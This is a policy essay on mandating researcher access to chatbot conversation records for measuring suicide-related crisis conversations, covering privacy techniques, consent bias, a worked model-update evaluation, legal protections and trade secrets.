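A secure research environment leaves the records unchanged, so the analysis loses no accuracy. But its operators will usually refuse to release very small counts, because a table showing one suicidal teenager in a small town could identify that teenager. If the minimum count were 10, and 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a team could expect to report a figure only for groups of about 6,700 users or more (10 ÷ 0.0015).

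Another option is to send the researchers' code to the data and return only the results. The Center for Humane Technology explains that the FDA's Sentinel system works this way with hospitals and insurers. The calculations are exact, but the researchers never read a record, so they may not notice that a label is wrong. The team that reanalysed Study 329, an antidepressant trial, found miscoded suicidal behaviour only because it could read the original forms. Results from several chatbot companies would also be hard to compare if each company defined "crisis" differently.

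Exact answers can also reveal private information about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks how many users in a town showed signs of a crisis, and the answer is 12. The researcher then repeats the question, excluding anyone who joined on March 3, and the answer is 11. Now the researcher knows that someone who joined that day showed signs of a crisis, and may be able to work out who.

Differential privacy, the random noise that Facebook added to its data on web links, makes this much harder. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls the amount, and a smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise. For a simple count of users, the most common method adds noise with this standard deviation:

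√2 ÷ ε

If ε is 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14 users, which hardly affects a count of 1,500 but makes a count of 15 useless. Each question also uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. If 100 questions share a total ε of 0.1 equally, each gets 0.001, and the standard deviation rises to about 1,400 users, almost as large as the count of 1,500. Adding noise therefore works much better for a few national statistics than for open-ended research, and it doesn't help when someone needs to read a conversation.

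Consent protects people's choices, but it changes who is in the data. The Center for Humane Technology points to the UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers. A chatbot project of the same size would include about 750 people who showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, if they joined as readily as everyone else. If they were half as likely to join, it would include about 375, and researchers would estimate the rate at 0.075% instead of 0.15%.

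The error would be much smaller if the law included everyone by default and let people opt out. If 10% of all users opted out, but 20% of those in crisis did, the measured rate would be about 0.133%, or 11% too low. Donation works better for measuring changes in the rate than the rate itself. If people in crisis are equally reluctant to donate before and after an update, a doubling of the rate will still look like a doubling.

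Teenagers would be hard to recruit for any study that needed a parent's consent. According to SmarterArticles, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils and found that children were using chatbots for reasons they wouldn't share with their parents or teachers.

### Did an update change the rate of crisis conversations?

Suppose a developer gives a new model to a random half of its accounts on June 1 and to the other half on June 29. A university team wants to know whether the new model changed how many people have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning.

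The team applies on July 1. It needs to know when each account received the new model and what else changed that month, such as the system prompt, the memory feature or the rules for rerouting distressed users. It also needs the classifier's score for each conversation, the classifier's version history, and a sample of conversations to read. The data must include every account in each half, even those whose owners stopped using the chatbot, because the new model may have driven unhappy people away.

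The panel approves the request in mid-August, and the team publishes its plan before seeing any data. The developer delivers the records in September. For the week of June 8, they show the following, per million accounts:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Users the classifier flagged | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Flags correct, out of 300 checked | 240 | 200 |
| Estimated real cases among flagged users | 1,200 | 1,200 |

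The classifier flagged 20% more users with the new model, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. But when clinicians read the conversations of 300 flagged users from each half, they found more false alarms with the new model. It asked people more often whether they were safe, and the classifier mistook those questions for signs of a crisis. After the team corrected for this, the difference disappeared, with a margin of error of about 12% either way. The team hid the chatbot's replies wherever the user's messages were clear enough without them, to keep the clinicians from guessing which model they were reading.

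The team also has to look for cases that the classifier missed. Reading random unflagged conversations would find very few, because even if the classifier had missed 1,200 people per million, a sample of 1,000 unflagged users would include only about one of them. It is much more efficient to read conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag. The classifier that Moore and colleagues used scored messages from 0 to 10 and flagged most kinds of behaviour from 7 upwards, but suicidal thoughts only from 9. Even with that stricter threshold, human reviewers confirmed 69 of its 81 flags for suicidal thoughts. A mandate should give researchers the scores as well as the final labels, so that they can find these near misses.

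Suppose 10,000 users per million in each half scored just below the threshold for a flag, and clinicians read the conversations of 500 from each. They find 10 real cases with the old model and 20 with the new one, which implies about 200 and 400 missed cases. Adding these brings the totals to 1,400 and 1,600, a rise of 14%. But with samples this small, the true change could plausibly be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about a third, so the team has to read several times as many conversations before it can report a change. If the developer had supplied only flagged conversations, the team would have reported no difference and had no reason to doubt it. Clinicians could still miss people who describe suicide in euphemisms that the classifier scores very low, so the team should also run a second classifier and read the conversations where the two disagree.

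Even a real increase in talk about suicide wouldn't prove that the new model harms people, because they may talk more openly to a chatbot that seems to care. The team would also need to judge the chatbot's replies and find out what happened afterwards to users who consented.

The team sends the developer its draft on December 1 and publishes in January, seven months after the update. The developer could still have influenced the answer, because it chose which accounts could receive the new model early and what the classifier would look for. It could also have changed the safety rules on the same day as the update, which would make the effects of the two changes impossible to separate. The dated history of changes would reveal this but wouldn't fix it.

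Developers won't always release updates at random. OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens, which has quiet hours and notifies parents about high-risk conversations, on August 18, 2026. It expected to finish in about two weeks everywhere except Australia, where full availability was due on September 8, according to SmarterArticles. With the right records, researchers could check whether flagged conversations became less common among teenagers elsewhere but not yet among Australians. This would be weaker evidence than a random release would provide, because a local event such as the start of a school term could produce the same pattern. Researchers would also have only about a week to compare, when most other countries had the full product and Australia did not.

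### Protection for researchers who don't ask the company

Researchers will still need data that companies haven't agreed to supply, if only to check the official records. Nicholas asks lawmakers to protect people who build tools that let users share their own conversations, even when the company hasn't authorised those tools. Facebook closed the accounts of the researchers behind NYU's Ad Observatory even though their volunteers had consented to the data collection.

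A good law would stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts for collecting logs with users' consent, sending scripted messages or opening test accounts. In return, researchers would have to protect personal information, avoid disrupting the service and report a dangerous flaw to the company before publishing its details. A law that only required "good faith" would be too vague, because researchers might learn only in court whether their project had qualified. Ethics approval or a plan posted in advance could serve as proof of good faith. Posting a plan would let journalists and independent researchers qualify without a university's support.

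Protection from lawsuits doesn't stop a company from redesigning its website so that a data collection tool no longer works. The law should also require developers to offer a complete export that includes the model version and the date of each message.

People who donate their chat logs to researchers need protection too. Matias and Epps report that OpenAI's lawyers requested a list of the people invited to the memorial of a teenager whose death was the subject of a lawsuit. People who know about that request may hesitate to donate logs from a very hard time in their lives if a court could order the researchers to hand them over. The law could bar courts from demanding donated logs from researchers, while still letting them demand the originals from the user or the company.

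### Surveillance, secrets and lawsuits

The strongest objection to a mandate is that strangers would read private conversations without asking each user. A second group of readers could still do harm, even though companies already scan those conversations with classifiers. The risk is smaller because researchers need to read only a few users' conversations. In the example above, clinicians read those of 1,600 users out of two million, or 0.08%. The law should also let people opt out, make it a crime to try to identify someone, and keep the records away from police and other government agencies, including the regulator. If a country can't guarantee that government agencies won't get the records, it would be better to rely on donated conversations and statistics.

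Companies also worry about trade secrets. Nicholas notes that competitors could use a chatbot's replies to build a cheaper copy, but they would need far more text than anyone could carry out of a secure research environment. Researchers need to know which version of a model wrote a reply, but they don't need to know how the company trained it. System prompts are harder to handle because they can reveal real product ideas. Researchers could read them inside the environment and describe the relevant parts in their papers. The law should state in advance that some measurements, such as minutes of use, can't count as secrets. It also shouldn't treat embarrassment as a commercial harm.

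A mandate could discourage companies from measuring harm. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, according to JCOTS, and an internal count of suicidal users could become evidence in the next one. If the law covered only what companies chose to measure, they could disclose less by measuring less. It should therefore require all large developers to record the same few types of events. These should be observable, such as a user stating a plan to die, because a company's lawyers will resist any category that attributes the harm to the chatbot.

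Giving companies immunity for whatever researchers find would be too generous, since lawsuits have revealed much of what the public knows about technology companies' unpublished research. Under a narrower rule, taking part in the research system could not be treated as an admission of fault, and anyone suing would have to get the original records through the courts, as they do now. Companies would still have some reason to choose a weak classifier, so outsiders need to test it.

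The cost to small firms is a fair concern, and a small app would often have too few records to study alone. At OpenAI's rates, an app with 50,000 weekly users would have about 75 with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A mandate could require small developers only to keep a version history and offer a complete export. The full duties should begin at a threshold based on hours of conversation instead of the number of users. Ten million people who talk to a companion for three hours a day produce eight times as many hours of conversation as 45 million people who use a chatbot for five minutes a day.

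Finally, quick access could produce poor research. SmarterArticles reports that one participant in the October conference called the situation a public health emergency, and that the coalition describes its literature review as a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy. Researchers under that pressure may publish the first alarming pattern they find. The environment could guard against this by giving each team half of its sample to explore and locking the other half until the team has posted an analysis plan. If the chatbot has no effect, a fluke in the first half has about a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction in the second.

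### What to require first

No single proposal deals with all of the problems that come from depending on company data:

| Problem | Proposal that would help most | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't check a published rate | A right to sampled logs and classifier scores | The company still extracts the sample |
| Rare crises are hard to study | Repositories of harmful and borderline cases, with ordinary ones for comparison | What happened to people afterwards |
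| Results cover only one chatbot | A shared query system | Differences in how companies label conversations |
| A company refuses to help | Data donation, with legal protection | Donors differ from other users |
| Researchers depend on company grants | A levy, or 3–5% of research budgets | Access to the records |

Legislators could start with the legal protection and the complete export, because neither requires a new regulator and both would help researchers immediately. Access to conversation text will take longer, since someone has to build the secure environment and decide who may enter it. Starting with one or two large developers and a few standard datasets would make sense. JCOTS recommends that legislators review the effects of any chatbot law after passing it. A review after two years could show whether the panel was approving requests and whether the test accounts were appearing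 in the data.

Developers should be required to keep records before any of this is in place. A fund or panel can still be useful if a government sets it up late, but nobody can study a model update if the developer has already deleted the conversations and no longer knows which users had which model.
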